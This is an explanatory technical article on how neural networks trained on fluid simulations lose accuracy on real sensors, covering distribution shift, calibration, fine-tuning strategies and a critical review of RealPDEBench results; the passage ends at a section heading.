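# Neural networks trained on simulated data and used on real sensors: reliability after distribution shift and fine-tuning

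## How a network trained on simulation can go wrong on a real sensor

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples, each an input paired with the right output, until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. Engineers use these networks to read or predict physical quantities such as the speed of a flow, the pressure on a wing, or the angle of attack (the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air). The training examples often come from computer simulations because measurements cost far more. When engineers then use the network in a wind tunnel or on a sensor in service, the air and the instrument both differ somewhat from what the simulation assumed, and the network's accuracy usually drops. This loss of accuracy is called the sim-to-real gap. It can go unnoticed because the network still returns plausible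 numbers.

### Why the training data are simulated

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves the equations of flow numerically on a mesh of small cells around an object. One run gives velocity and pressure in every cell for conditions the engineer chose, so each run is a training example with the right answer attached. Measurements are much scarcer. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, a collection of paired measurements and simulations, attribute this to the cost of building rigs and the experience needed to measure well. Even a good rig captures only part of the flow. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025), in *Fluid Intelligence*, note that physical tests give data only at a finite set of points, on the surface, or in single planes, and that some regions, such as the underside of a car, stay out of view. Particle image velocimetry (PIV), the usual way to measure a plane,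 calculates velocity from pairs of photographs of small particles in the flow.

The networks do two jobs. An estimator takes sensor readings and returns one or a few quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as an angle of attack from a handful of pressure readings. *Fine Tuning a Simulation-Driven Estimator* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a network trained on 10,000 simulated cases infers the parameters of a set of water tanks from a record of their inputs and outputs.

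A surrogate replaces the simulation or the experiment. It takes a shape and the flow conditions and returns a whole field, such as the pressure at every point of a wing. Ashton and colleagues report that a surrogate produces a result in under a second, while a conventional simulation needs many hours. Some surrogates predict motion instead. They take the first few frames of a flow, predict the next one, and then use their own predictions as inputs for later frames, a procedure called a rollout. An estimator fails by giving a wrong number, but a surrogate can fail in odder ways, such as predicting a pressure field that is right almost everywhere but has the shock wave in the wrong place.

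### What the simulation leaves out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between simulation and reality as the sum of many small gaps rather than a single one. The survey is about robots, but most of the gaps it lists also apply to a pressure sensor.

Some of the mismatch between simulated and real data comes from the sensor itself. Real sensor noise is often non-Gaussian and correlated in time, and it changes with the state of the system, while many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. A sensor can also have a bias, a steady offset that averaging does not remove.

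The flow around the instrument also differs. Simulated flow usually enters perfectly uniform, but Hu and colleagues point out that this can't be strictly guaranteed in a water tunnel. The tunnel walls and the object's mounting disturb the flow. Some unmeasured variables also affect the result, such as slight bending of the wing under load.

The simulation itself also introduces error. Turbulence contains eddies of a vast range of sizes, and the computation needed to resolve all of them grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to viscosity in the flow. Industry therefore uses simplified turbulence models. Reynolds-averaged (RANS) methods compute the mean flow and model the effect of all the fluctuations, while large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies and models only the small ones. The mesh adds numerical error, which shrinks towards zero as the mesh is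 refined, but refinement does not correct a wrong turbulence model.

A surrogate model trained on computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations inherits their errors. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2,300 simulations of a NASA research aircraft. It reproduced the simulated lift, drag and pitching moment almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). But near the suction peak and the shock, its predictions differed visibly from wind-tunnel measurements made with pressure-sensitive paint. The high R² measured only agreement with the CFD simulations, which were the source of the error.

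### Covariate shift and concept shift

A network's inputs x and the right outputs y follow a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y|x) describes which output is right for that input. The source is the data the network first trained on, here from the simulation, and the target is the data it is later applied to, here from the real sensor. Any difference between the source and target distributions is a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, so the network receives unfamiliar inputs, but the right output for a given input stays the same. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right output.

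| Source of the gap | What happens | Kind of shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions that few simulations covered | Rare or new inputs, same right answers | Covariate |
| Random sensor noise | Readings scatter into patterns no simulation produced | Mostly covariate |
| Steady sensor bias | The same reading belongs to a different true value | Concept |
| Unmeasured variables | Same inputs, different output | Concept |
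| Non-uniform inflow | New input patterns if a sensor registers it, a hidden influence if none does | Either |
| Simplified turbulence model | Simulated flow is wrong for the given conditions | Concept |
| Numerical error | The same, but smaller on a finer mesh | Concept |

This sorting is approximate. Strictly speaking, noise also changes p(y|x), because a noisy reading no longer determines the true value. The entry for inflow shows that the kind of shift depends on the network's inputs as well as on the physics.

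Ashton and colleagues describe two public simulation datasets that disagree in this way, both covering the same open-source car body. One holds 487 time-resolved runs on meshes of about 160 million cells, and the other holds 8,000 steady RANS runs on meshes of about 23 million. Their drag coefficients have limited overlap, even for the one body type they share, so a network trained on one set would be wrong by the standard of the other. Part of the disagreement comes from the wheels, which turn in one dataset and stand still in the other, rather than from solver error. A network given wheel speed as an input could account for that part.

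The textbook definition of concept shift also fails for inputs that the source never produced, a problem that *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) sets out formally. Suppose the tunnel delivers a reading of 1.3 and no simulation ever went above 1.2. The source has no p(y|x) at 1.3 to compare with the target's, so the size of the concept shift at that point is arbitrary. The paper instead pairs target inputs with nearby source inputs using optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If each input has a single correct output, given by f_S in the source and f_T in the target, the concept shift is the average distance between f_S(x_S) and f_T(x_T) over those pairs. Estimating it requires correct outputs from both source and target. An engineer who has only the readings can tell that the network is extrapolating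 at 1.3 but can't estimate the concept shift.

### One reading, two possible angles

A hypothetical case with one sensor shows the effect of a concept shift. A pressure tap on a wing gives a pressure coefficient c (pressure scaled to have no units), from which the network has to estimate the angle of attack in degrees. In the simulation, c = 0.10 × angle, so the network learns the inverse, angle = 10c, and makes no error on simulated data.

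In the real tunnel the relation is c = 0.09 × angle + 0.05. The network's estimate becomes 10 × (0.09 × angle + 0.05), which is 0.9 × angle + 0.5, so its error is 0.5 − 0.1 × angle. At 2 degrees the tap reads 0.23 and the network returns 2.3, an error of +0.3. At 12 degrees the tap reads 1.13 and the network returns 11.3, an error of −0.7. At 5 degrees the error is zero, so someone who checked the sensor only at that angle would conclude that it was accurate.

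None of this can be detected from the readings alone. Between 0 and 12 degrees, the simulation produces values of c from 0 to 1.20 and the tunnel produces values from 0.05 to 1.13, so the tunnel readings all fall within the range the network trained on. They look like readings from a simulated wing that moved between 0.5 and 11.3 degrees. This is called a silent failure, because the output is wrong but neither the network nor the usual score reveals it.

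*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version of this result. Even if an engineer has complete knowledge of the source inputs and outputs and of the target inputs, accuracy on the target is identifiable without further assumptions only if that knowledge determines p(y|x) in the target. In general it does not, because p(y|x) can change in any way while p(x) stays the same. The proof is for classifiers, but the reasoning requires only that the error depend on the right answer, so it also applies to a network that returns an angle.

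Target error is much easier to estimate under a pure covariate shift. If the target inputs lie inside the source range and the right answers have not changed, the engineer can calculate the target error by averaging the errors on source data, each weighted by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of how often that input occurs in target and source. For the invented sensor, this method gives an error of zero, because the error on every simulated reading is zero, but the true error reaches 0.7 degrees. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes a pure covariate shift, and this sensor's shift is not one.

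Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on a dataset of 1.37 million loans. When only the link between a borrower's features and the outcome changed, the monitors' readings did not change at all. They could not have changed, because none of the monitors uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents this result as a structural check. More elaborate monitors, which track how much a model relies on each input, cannot detect such a change either, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows with a worked counterexample. Input monitors are still useful for detecting covariate shift, but detecting a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged requires measurements with known right answers. For the pressure tap, that means setting the wing to a known angle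 and checking the network's output.

Domain randomisation varies noise, sensor settings and conditions widely in the simulated data so that real data fall inside the range. It, too, is mainly a treatment for covariate shift. Varying the noise more widely does not correct a turbulence model that is wrong in the same way in every run.

### Reliability as four properties

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, a definition it takes from an international standard. For a network trained on simulated data and used on a real sensor, "as required" covers at least four separate properties, and a network can have one without the others.

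The most basic measure is accuracy on the target, the average error on measured data not used in training. It is usually reported as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For the invented sensor, tested once each at 2, 5 and 12 degrees, the RMSE is 0.44 degrees.

Average accuracy depends on where the test points lie, so accuracy across the whole operating range has to be checked separately. NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and mentions breaking the results down by segment of the data. For a sensor on a wing, these segments might be ranges of angle or speed. A stall-warning sensor has to be accurate at high angles, but these may make up so little of the test data that errors there hardly affect the average.

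A surrogate also has to get the large-scale physics right. Hu and colleagues measure this by splitting the predicted and measured fields into frequency bands with a Fourier transform and computing the error in each band. The low-frequency error covers the mean flow and the main vortices, which engineers usually care about most. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) report a severe failure of this kind in *Frozen in Time*. They took Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on simulations of 19 physical scenarios, and trained it further on flow past a cylinder, first simulated and then measured by PIV. Real vortices peel off the cylinder on alternate sides, but in one version of the training the predicted flow froze, and its velocity field at step 60 was nearly identical to the one at step 20. A single-step test can miss this kind of failure, because copying the last frame scores well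 in a slow flow. On one of the paper's datasets, a simulation of shallow water on a planet, copying gives a normalised error of only 0.026.

Many networks return an uncertainty with each output. A network is calibrated if this uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, so about 90% of the true values should fall inside its 90% intervals. Calibration tends to fail under shift. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested it on car aerodynamics, on crash simulations, and on airfoils at angles of attack outside the training range. Rescaling the uncertainty on familiar data corrected its overall size on that data, but could not make it grow as fast as the error under shift. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) moved a surrogate for plasma stability from one fusion machine to another, and then to the most remote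 conditions of the second. The intervals widened, but not by enough, and the average mismatch between stated and actual coverage rose from 0.031 to 0.089.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure the spread of their answers. This would be useless for the invented sensor because every network trained on the simulation learns angle = 10c. At 12 degrees, they would all return 11.3, and the spread would be zero.

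### Three ways to fine-tune

Using a simulation-trained network on real data without further training is called zero-shot use. If the errors are too large, the standard remedy is fine-tuning, and the initial training on simulations is then called pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that lowers the error on a new, usually much smaller dataset.

To see whether pretraining on simulations and then fine-tuning was worthwhile, we can compare the fine-tuned network's error on the target with its zero-shot error, and with the error of the same network trained from scratch (from random starting weights) on the same target data. If the fine-tuned network does worse than the one trained from scratch, pretraining did harm, which is called negative transfer. Without the second comparison, an improvement over the zero-shot error doesn't show whether the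 simulations contributed anything.

Fine-tuning all layers gives the network the most freedom to fit the new data, but also to fit noise in a small dataset and overwrite what it learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning only the last layers leaves fewer weights to fit. *Fine Tuning a Simulation-Driven Estimator* freezes the early layers and retrains the final ones on a few hundred to a thousand new simulated cases. This approach comes from image recognition, where early layers learn general features such as edges and late layers learn features specific to the dataset. That pattern does not always hold for flows. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) took a network that supplies the effect of small eddies in a coarse simulation and moved it between pairs of simulated turbulent flows. They retrained one layer at a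 time, using a tenth of the original number of samples. Retraining the second layer worked best in all three pairs. In one pair, retraining the tenth and last hidden layer was no better than not retraining at all. They attribute this to a difference between the two flows at large scales, which the deep layers could not learn.

*Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (2026) describes a reactor-cooling network whose power input had a different meaning in simulation and experiment. The simulation used the heating power actually delivered, in watts, while the experiment recorded only the power setpoint that the operators had commanded. Fine-tuning with the input layers fully frozen gave a low training error, but the predictions became unstable once the network ran on its own outputs, and the validation error rose to ten times the training error.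 Fine-tuning all the layers, at different learning rates, fixed the problem. When the meaning of an input changes, the layers near the input probably have to change too.

The remaining option is to freeze the whole network and add a correction. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with their aircraft surrogate by training a small extra network to predict the measured pressure from the surrogate's internal features, the speed and the angle. They trained it on paint measurements at seven angles for each of two speeds. On two angles held back at each speed, its average error was 2.3 to 2.7% of the measured pressure range, and it beat interpolation between the neighbouring measurements in every case. However, the held-back angles all lay between training angles, and the speeds were the same two as in training. They write that they do not yet know whether the correction holds outside the measured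 conditions.

A frozen network cannot forget, since an engineer can always remove the correction. With the other two forms, the network forgets, losing accuracy on its source data as it adapts to the target. Mian and colleagues found that training Walrus on the PIV data raised its rollout error on the simulated cylinder from 0.045 to 0.377. Mixing in just 1% of simulated data brought that error below 0.13.

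Under a concept shift, the network has to forget some of what it learned from simulation, because the old answers are wrong for the real sensor. If c is its only input, it cannot return both 2.3 and 2.0 for a reading of 0.23. But real data seldom cover the whole operating range. Where there are none, the simulation was the network's only source of information, and forgetting it leaves nothing better in its place.

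### Fine-tuning the pressure sensor at one angle

Suppose the tunnel team in the invented sensor example has time to measure at one angle, 2 degrees. The network's output is 0.3 degrees too high there, so they fine-tune only an offset, which gives angle = 10c − 0.3. This is both the smallest possible last-layer fine-tuning and the simplest possible added correction. The error at 2 degrees is now zero, but at 12 degrees the network returns 11.0, and the error has grown from −0.7 to −1.0.

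Adjusting both the slope and the offset does not help, because infinitely many lines fit the data at 2 degrees exactly. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from the pretrained values with the same step size for both, ends at the line closest to those values, roughly angle = 9.93c − 0.28. The true inverse has a slope of 11.1, so fine-tuning has moved the slope further from the correct value.

| True angle | Reading c | Error before | Error after fitting the offset | Error after fitting slope and offset |
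| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2° | 0.23 | +0.3° | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| 5° | 0.50 | 0.0° | −0.3° | −0.32° |
| 12° | 1.13 | −0.7° | −1.0° | −1.06° |
| RMSE over the three | | 0.44° | 0.60° | 0.64° |

If the test data also come from 2 degrees, as they would if the team split a single tunnel session into training and test sets, the score is perfect in both cases. The error on that test set falls from 0.3 degrees to zero, while the error across the range grows.

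One further measurement at 12 degrees would remove the error at every angle, but only because the invented relation is a straight line. Two points fix its slope and intercept, giving about angle = 11.1c − 0.56. On a real wing, the relation bends at high angles as the flow begins to separate from the surface, so two points would be of little use for predicting angles beyond them.

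## Water-tunnel and flame measurements paired with matching simulations

Few datasets let researchers compare zero-shot use, training from scratch and fine-tuning on the same measured data, because few experiments come with a simulation of every run. Hu and colleagues built RealPDEBench, released in January 2026, to allow this comparison. It contains 368 measured flows and a simulation of each, for a total of 736 trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of about 2,000 to 4,000 frames showing one flow under fixed conditions. The network receives a short sequence of frames and predicts the ones that follow.

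| System | Pairs | What varies between trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cylinder | 92 | Flow speed (Reynolds numbers from 1,800 to 12,000) |
| Controlled cylinder | 96 | Flow speed, and how fast a motor moves the cylinder from side to side (0.5 to 1.4 Hz) |
| Vibrating cylinder | 51 | Flow speed, and the mass of a cylinder that swings freely in the wake of a fixed one |
| Foil | 99 | Flow speed, and the angle of attack of a tapered wing (0 to 20 degrees) |
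| Swirl flame | 30 | Share of ammonia in the methane fuel (0 to 80%), and the ratio of fuel to air |

### From photographs to velocities

The four flow systems come from one water tunnel with a test section a metre long and 30 cm square. The team seeded the water with hollow glass spheres 10 micrometres across and lit them with a sheet of laser light 2 mm thick. A camera under the floor took 400 photographs a second, or 500 for the vibrating cylinder. PIV software divided each photograph into small overlapping windows and calculated how far the particles in each window had moved by the next photograph. This gives two velocity components in the lit plane, but no pressure and no motion perpendicular to the plane.

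The team removed implausible vectors from these velocity measurements and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. For the cylinder, they also averaged over a sliding window of ten time steps to reduce noise. They checked the PIV velocity in undisturbed water against the tunnel's calibrated speed. All errors reported on these flows are therefore relative to cleaned and smoothed measurements, which may favour networks that produce smooth output.

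For the flame, a camera recorded the ultraviolet light that OH radicals emit, which indicates where heat is released. Each frame has one number per pixel. The paper gives the camera speed as 4,000 frames a second in one place and 2,000 in another, while RealPDEBench's *Dataset Download* page gives 4,000. It also lists about 0.2 GB of measured flame data and about 110 GB of simulated data. The simulated data is larger because it also includes temperature, pressure, velocity and the concentrations of several chemical species.

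### How the simulations match the experiments

Each experiment has one matching simulation, run with the same Reynolds number, angle, forcing frequency or fuel mixture. The pairs match only in these conditions, not in timing. A simulated wake sheds its vortices at different times from the real one, so frame 500 of the simulation may not look like frame 500 of the film.

The tunnel and the simulation still differ physically. The tunnel's incoming flow has a turbulence intensity of up to 1%, while the simulation treats it as uniform. For the cylinders, the team used a two-dimensional solver, reasoning that a cylinder reaching almost to the tunnel floor behaves like an infinitely long one, but real wakes at these Reynolds numbers are still three-dimensional. The same starting frames can therefore evolve differently in the tunnel and in the solver, which is a concept shift.

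The flame needed an extra step because its large-eddy simulation, which tracks 38 chemical species and 184 reactions, does not produce the light that the camera records. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network to translate simulated quantities into camera images, using pairs of simulated and real frames. "Simulation-only" training on the flame therefore depends on some real images. The translation is probably also rough, because a simulated turbulent flame doesn't match the real one from moment to moment.

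### Three training regimes and one test set

Suppose a system has N pairs. Of the N measured trajectories, n go to training, and the rest split evenly between validation and test. The three regimes differ only in what the network trains on:

- Simulated training uses the N simulated trajectories, and the network then meets the real test data zero-shot.
- Real training uses the n measured trajectories.
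- Fine-tuning starts with the N simulated trajectories and continues with the n measured ones.

To make training on simulated data more realistic, the team added noise to the simulated fields. They also hid the pressure at random, so that the network could use pressure when available but still work on PIV data, which have none.

They trained ten networks in each regime, which gives 50 combinations of network and system. U-Net is a convolutional network from image processing. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) works on the frequency components of the field, and MWT does something similar with wavelets. WDNO is a diffusion model, which generates the future frames from random noise. DeepONet, Transolver, GK-Transformer and the convolutional CNO are other designs for learning the solutions of physical equations. DPOT is a transformer, used in a small and a large version. Unlike the others, it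 had already been pretrained by its developers on simulations of many different equations.

Most of the nine metrics measure error. Besides RMSE, the main one is the relative error, ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖, which divides the size of the error by the size of the measured field, so slow flows count as much as fast ones. Others compare the energy of the velocity fluctuations, the timing of periodic motion, or the mean velocity profile.

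The update ratio measures training speed. It is the number of weight updates fine-tuning needs to match the best RMSE of real training, divided by the number real training needs to reach that RMSE. FNO on the cylinder has a ratio of 0.11, so after pretraining it needed about a ninth of the updates. The ratio leaves out the updates spent on pretraining itself. It also concerns computing time, which is usually cheaper than time in a water tunnel.

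A ratio below 1 also does not guarantee that pretraining improves the network. MWT on the cylinder has a ratio of 0.93, but its final test error was higher with pretraining than without. This can happen if the ratio is calculated from validation data, which Hu and colleagues plot when they illustrate the ratio for the flame.

### Training on measurements roughly halved the error

Training on measurements instead of simulations reduced the relative error by 9.39% to 78.91%, depending on the network and the system. The reduction was smallest for WDNO on the foil, where the error fell from 0.0490 to 0.0444. U-Net's error on the same foil fell from 0.0745 to 0.0159.

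The table gives averages over the ten networks, except for the flame, where the figures are for U-Net alone.

| System | RMSE, simulated | RMSE, real | RMSE, fine-tuned | Relative error, simulated | Relative error, real | Relative error, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cylinder | 0.0752 | 0.0692 | 0.0613 | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Controlled cylinder | 0.0268 | 0.0123 | 0.0119 | 19.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
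| Vibrating cylinder | 0.0337 | 0.0148 | 0.0143 | 24.3% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Foil | 0.0269 | 0.0146 | 0.0128 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Flame (U-Net) | 0.0358 | 0.0216 | 0.0213 | 72.9% | 54.9% | 54.0% |

Training on real measurements reduced error far more than adding simulations did. It roughly halved the average relative error in all four flow systems. Pretraining on simulations before the real data lowered the average RMSE by a further 3 to 12%.

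Unfamiliar operating conditions are unlikely to explain the gap between training on simulated data and training on real data, because the simulations covered the same conditions as the experiments. Sensor noise probably explains part of the gap, even though the team added noise to the simulations. They don't report results for the same networks trained without it, so we can't tell how much it helped. A large part of the gap is likely concept shift, caused by physics that the solvers leave out.

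Errors in the predicted timing of the flow support the same conclusion. Frequency error compares the predicted and measured spectra over time. For U-Net on the controlled cylinder, it was 46.8 after training on simulated data, 23.1 after training on real data and 18.9 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning succeeded most clearly in predicting the mean velocity behind the cylinder over a 200-step rollout. The matching simulation differed from the measured profile by 0.057 on average. Networks trained on simulations differed by 0.031 to 0.085, but after fine-tuning all ten differed by only 0.013 to 0.035, less than the simulation did. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, since they start from measured frames and the simulation does not. Good averages like these also do not rule out damage to the large-scale flow, such as the frozen wake that Mian and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

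The best network for a single prediction was not always the best for a rollout. On the cylinder, the fine-tuned CNO had an RMSE of 0.0403 after one round of prediction, compared with 0.0584 for MWT. After three rounds, CNO's RMSE had doubled to 0.0805, while MWT's had risen only to 0.0657.

### Whether simulated pretraining "consistently improves" accuracy

In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hu and colleagues still claim that simulated pretraining "consistently improves both accuracy and convergence". The averages for the four flow systems support the accuracy claim, but in nine of the 50 combinations, the RMSE was higher with simulated pretraining than without it.

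| System | Network | RMSE, real | RMSE, fine-tuned | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cylinder | MWT | 0.0540 | 0.0584 | +8.1% |
| Cylinder | DPOT, large | 0.0390 | 0.0394 | +1.0% |
| Controlled cylinder | DPOT, small | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | +1.2% |
| Controlled cylinder | DPOT, large | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | +1.2% |
| Foil | DeepONet | 0.0222 | 0.0226 | +1.8% |
| Foil | DPOT, small | 0.0106 | 0.0109 | +2.8% |
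| Foil | DPOT, large | 0.0105 | 0.0109 | +3.8% |
| Flame | GK-Transformer | 0.0247 | 0.0258 | +4.5% |
| Flame | DPOT, small | 0.0209 | 0.0211 | +1.0% |

Six of the nine cases are DPOT, whose "real training" starts from weights already pretrained on other simulations, not random ones. Its results therefore compare general pretraining alone with general pretraining followed by matched simulations. The remaining three cases are negative transfer in the strict sense. In the other four DPOT combinations, the extra simulations helped, most of all for the small version on the cylinder (0.0586 to 0.0440).

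Most of these increases are too small to mean much. The results table has a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, and a different random start could easily change an RMSE by 1 or 2%. But many of the improvements are just as small, such as U-Net's on the controlled cylinder, from 0.0080 to 0.0079. The largest gains were for the diffusion model WDNO, whose RMSE fell by 35% on the foil, 26% on the cylinder and 17% on the flame. The phrase "consistently improves" therefore overstates the results, which usually show an improvement but often only a slight one.

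Whether pretraining helps also depends on the metric. GK-Transformer's RMSE on the cylinder fell by 17% with pretraining, from 0.1196 to 0.0995, but its relative error rose slightly, from 0.0898 to 0.0908.

One of the published improvements looks like a copying error. Transolver's fine-tuned results on the foil are identical to GK-Transformer's, including an RMSE of 0.0138, except that its R² is 0.964 and GK-Transformer's is 0.982. Two models with the same RMSE on the same test data can't have different R² values. Transolver's R² implies an RMSE of about 0.020, which is still better than its 0.0220 without pretraining but would raise the foil average from 0.0128 to about 0.0134.

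### The flame remained hard in every regime

On the flame, U-Net's RMSE was 0.0358 with simulated training and 0.0216 with real training, and fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.0213. Even the best relative errors stayed above 50%. U-Net's R², which would be 0 for a model that always predicted the average, was 0.29, 0.74 and 0.75 in the three regimes, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 on the foil.

Pretraining helped weaker networks more. WDNO's R² rose from 0.20 with training on real data alone to 0.45 with fine-tuning, but WDNO still did much worse than a U-Net trained only on real data. Pretraining also saved time, with update ratios of 0.57 for U-Net and 0.26 for WDNO.

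After training on simulated data, WDNO and Transolver had negative R² values, meaning they did worse than a constant prediction, even though the translator network had already learned from real images. With only 30 flame conditions, the test set can contain only a few, so small differences between networks on this system deserve little weight.

### Later results and a puzzle in the cylinder data

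After real training, the average RMSE for the plain cylinder is roughly five times that for the controlled cylinder, although both experiments used a 30 mm cylinder in the same tunnel at similar speeds. For the plain cylinder, real training halved the average relative error but lowered the average RMSE by only 8%. GK-Transformer had a lower RMSE there after simulated training (0.0876) than after real training (0.1196), but its relative error was about three times as large (0.294 against 0.090). A few trajectories with very large absolute errors could produce this pattern.

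*ReAl*, a paper from October 2026, provides a clue. Xu, Xu and colleagues used the four flow systems to test a method for correcting trained networks. They left out one cylinder trajectory because its frames were misaligned in space and time after their processing. Their U-Net, trained on real data, had an RMSE of 0.0082 on the cylinder, compared with 0.0700 in the original paper. The U-Net results are much closer on the other three systems: 0.0089 in *ReAl* against 0.0080 in the original paper on the controlled cylinder, 0.0058 against 0.0085 on the vibrating one, and 0.0082 against 0.0100 on the foil.

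The excluded trajectory may therefore account for much of the original cylinder error. But Xu and colleagues also used a larger U-Net and a different set-up, and the misalignment may have arisen in their own processing. Neither paper tests the effect of removing the trajectory, so for now the cylinder's relative errors are safer to rely on than its RMSEs of 0.0752, 0.0692 and 0.0613.

ReAl keeps the original network frozen and adds a small second network of about 5 million weights. In the first training stage, the small network learns to generate the fine detail missing from the frozen network's prediction. In the second, it produces four rollouts from the same starting frames, and training favours the corrections that led to the most accurate final frames.

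ReAl lowered the RMSE over a single block of ten predicted frames by about a third on average, whether the networks were trained on simulations or measurements. The largest gain was for a simulation-trained FNO on the vibrating cylinder, where the RMSE fell from 0.0452 to 0.0132. A simulation-trained DPOT on the cylinder did not improve (0.0235 before, 0.0236 after).

The correction improved long rollouts more. Over 200 frames, the RMSE of a DPOT trained on real foil data grew by a factor of 1,360 without the correction and 10.9 with it.

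Even with these gains, the simulation-trained network with ReAl had a higher error than the plain network trained on real data in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and system. The exception was FNO on the foil, with an error of 0.0122 against 0.0134. Xu and colleagues did not test pretraining followed by fine-tuning, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that simulated pretraining helps.

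### Test conditions, data splits and a single tunnel

Hu and colleagues split the measured data by operating condition, so a Reynolds number used for testing should not appear in the real training data. They do not state whether it appears in the simulated training data, but their description implies that it does, because pretraining uses all N simulations, each matched to a real experiment, and some of those experiments are set aside for testing.

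They attribute part of the gain from pretraining to the wider range of conditions in the simulated data. But with one simulation per experiment, the simulations can add only the conditions of the validation and test experiments to those in the real training set. The pretrained network has therefore probably seen a simulated version of every flow in the test, while the network trained from scratch has not. An engineer could often do the same by simulating the conditions of interest in advance. Still, the results don't show how much pretraining would help under conditions that nobody had simulated. A simple way to find out would be to pretrain only on the simulations that match the n real training experiments.

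The RealPDEBench website defines a "seen" test subset, made up of held-out time windows from conditions used in training. It is unclear whether the main results include these windows. If they do, the test is easier than one split by condition. Even a split with no shared conditions mostly tests interpolation, because the Reynolds numbers of the cylinder experiments were only about 100 apart. Hu and colleagues list the lack of tests far outside the training range as a limitation.

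The main results also use a single split for each system. Pretraining should matter most when measurements are very scarce, but the benchmark does not report how the benefit changes with fewer measurements. Because every test uses real data, the benchmark does not measure forgetting either.

The most important gap for use on a sensor in service is that all the flow measurements come from one tunnel and all the flame images from one burner. A slight unevenness in the tunnel's inflow or a small error in the PIV calibration would appear in both the fine-tuning data and the test data. A network that learned these quirks would score better on the benchmark but could do worse in another tunnel.

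## Fine-tuning that lowers average error and damages the large-scale flow

Fine-tuning can lower a network's average error but worsen its prediction of the mean flow and the main vortices. *PhysGuard* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in RealPDEBench's cylinder wake. Fine-tuning CNO on the measured flows lowered its RMSE by 31%, from 0.07239 to 0.04988, but raised its low-frequency error by 15%, from 0.01379 to 0.01585. An engineer who checked only the RMSE would miss this increase.

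This result was an exception among the twelve pairs of network and system that Zhou and colleagues tested. They trained four networks on simulations of three systems (the cylinder, the controlled cylinder and the flame), then fine-tuned all the weights on measurements. Ordinary fine-tuning raised low-frequency error only for CNO on the cylinder, and RMSE only for Transolver on the cylinder. It lowered both errors in the other ten pairs, and it cut low-frequency error by 26 to 84% on the controlled cylinder and the flame.

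| Network, on the cylinder | RMSE before fine-tuning | RMSE after | Low-frequency error before | Low-frequency error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNO | 0.08060 | 0.06487 | 0.01829 | 0.01651 |
| CNO | 0.07239 | 0.04988 | 0.01379 | 0.01585 |
| DeepONet | 0.10072 | 0.09309 | 0.02793 | 0.02527 |
| Transolver | 0.11147 | 0.11236 | 0.03362 | 0.03349 |

A second measure, the relative low-frequency error, shows damage in FNO as well as CNO. It divides the error at each low frequency by the measured strength of the flow at that frequency, so weak components count as much as strong ones. After fine-tuning, it rose from 0.532 to 0.657 for CNO and from 0.690 to 0.794 for FNO. Since FNO's ordinary low-frequency error fell, fine-tuning probably improved FNO's predictions of the strongest large-scale components and worsened those of the weaker ones.

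### How the total can fall while one part grows

If the frequency bands of a Fourier transform cover the whole field without overlapping, the squared error splits exactly between them, a property that Cho and Park (2026), in *Beyond Simulation*, use to correct fine-tuned networks:

‖ŷ − y‖² = Σ_b ‖P_b(ŷ − y)‖²

Here ŷ is the predicted field, y is the measured one, and P_b keeps only the part of a field that lies in band b.

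Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's squared error is 100 units, with 20 in the low-frequency band, 30 in the middle band and 50 in the high band. After fine-tuning, the bands have 26, 12 and 10 units, for a total of 48. The overall RMSE has fallen by 31%, because √0.48 ≈ 0.69, but the RMSE in the low-frequency band has risen by 14%, because √1.3 ≈ 1.14. Both percentages are close to CNO's.

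Training on squared error minimises only the total error, so it can lower that total while making the large-scale flow worse. Hu and colleagues noticed a related pattern in their own networks. Most were trained on pointwise errors, and they did better on local detail than on global properties such as the timing of the flow.

### Whether noise is to blame

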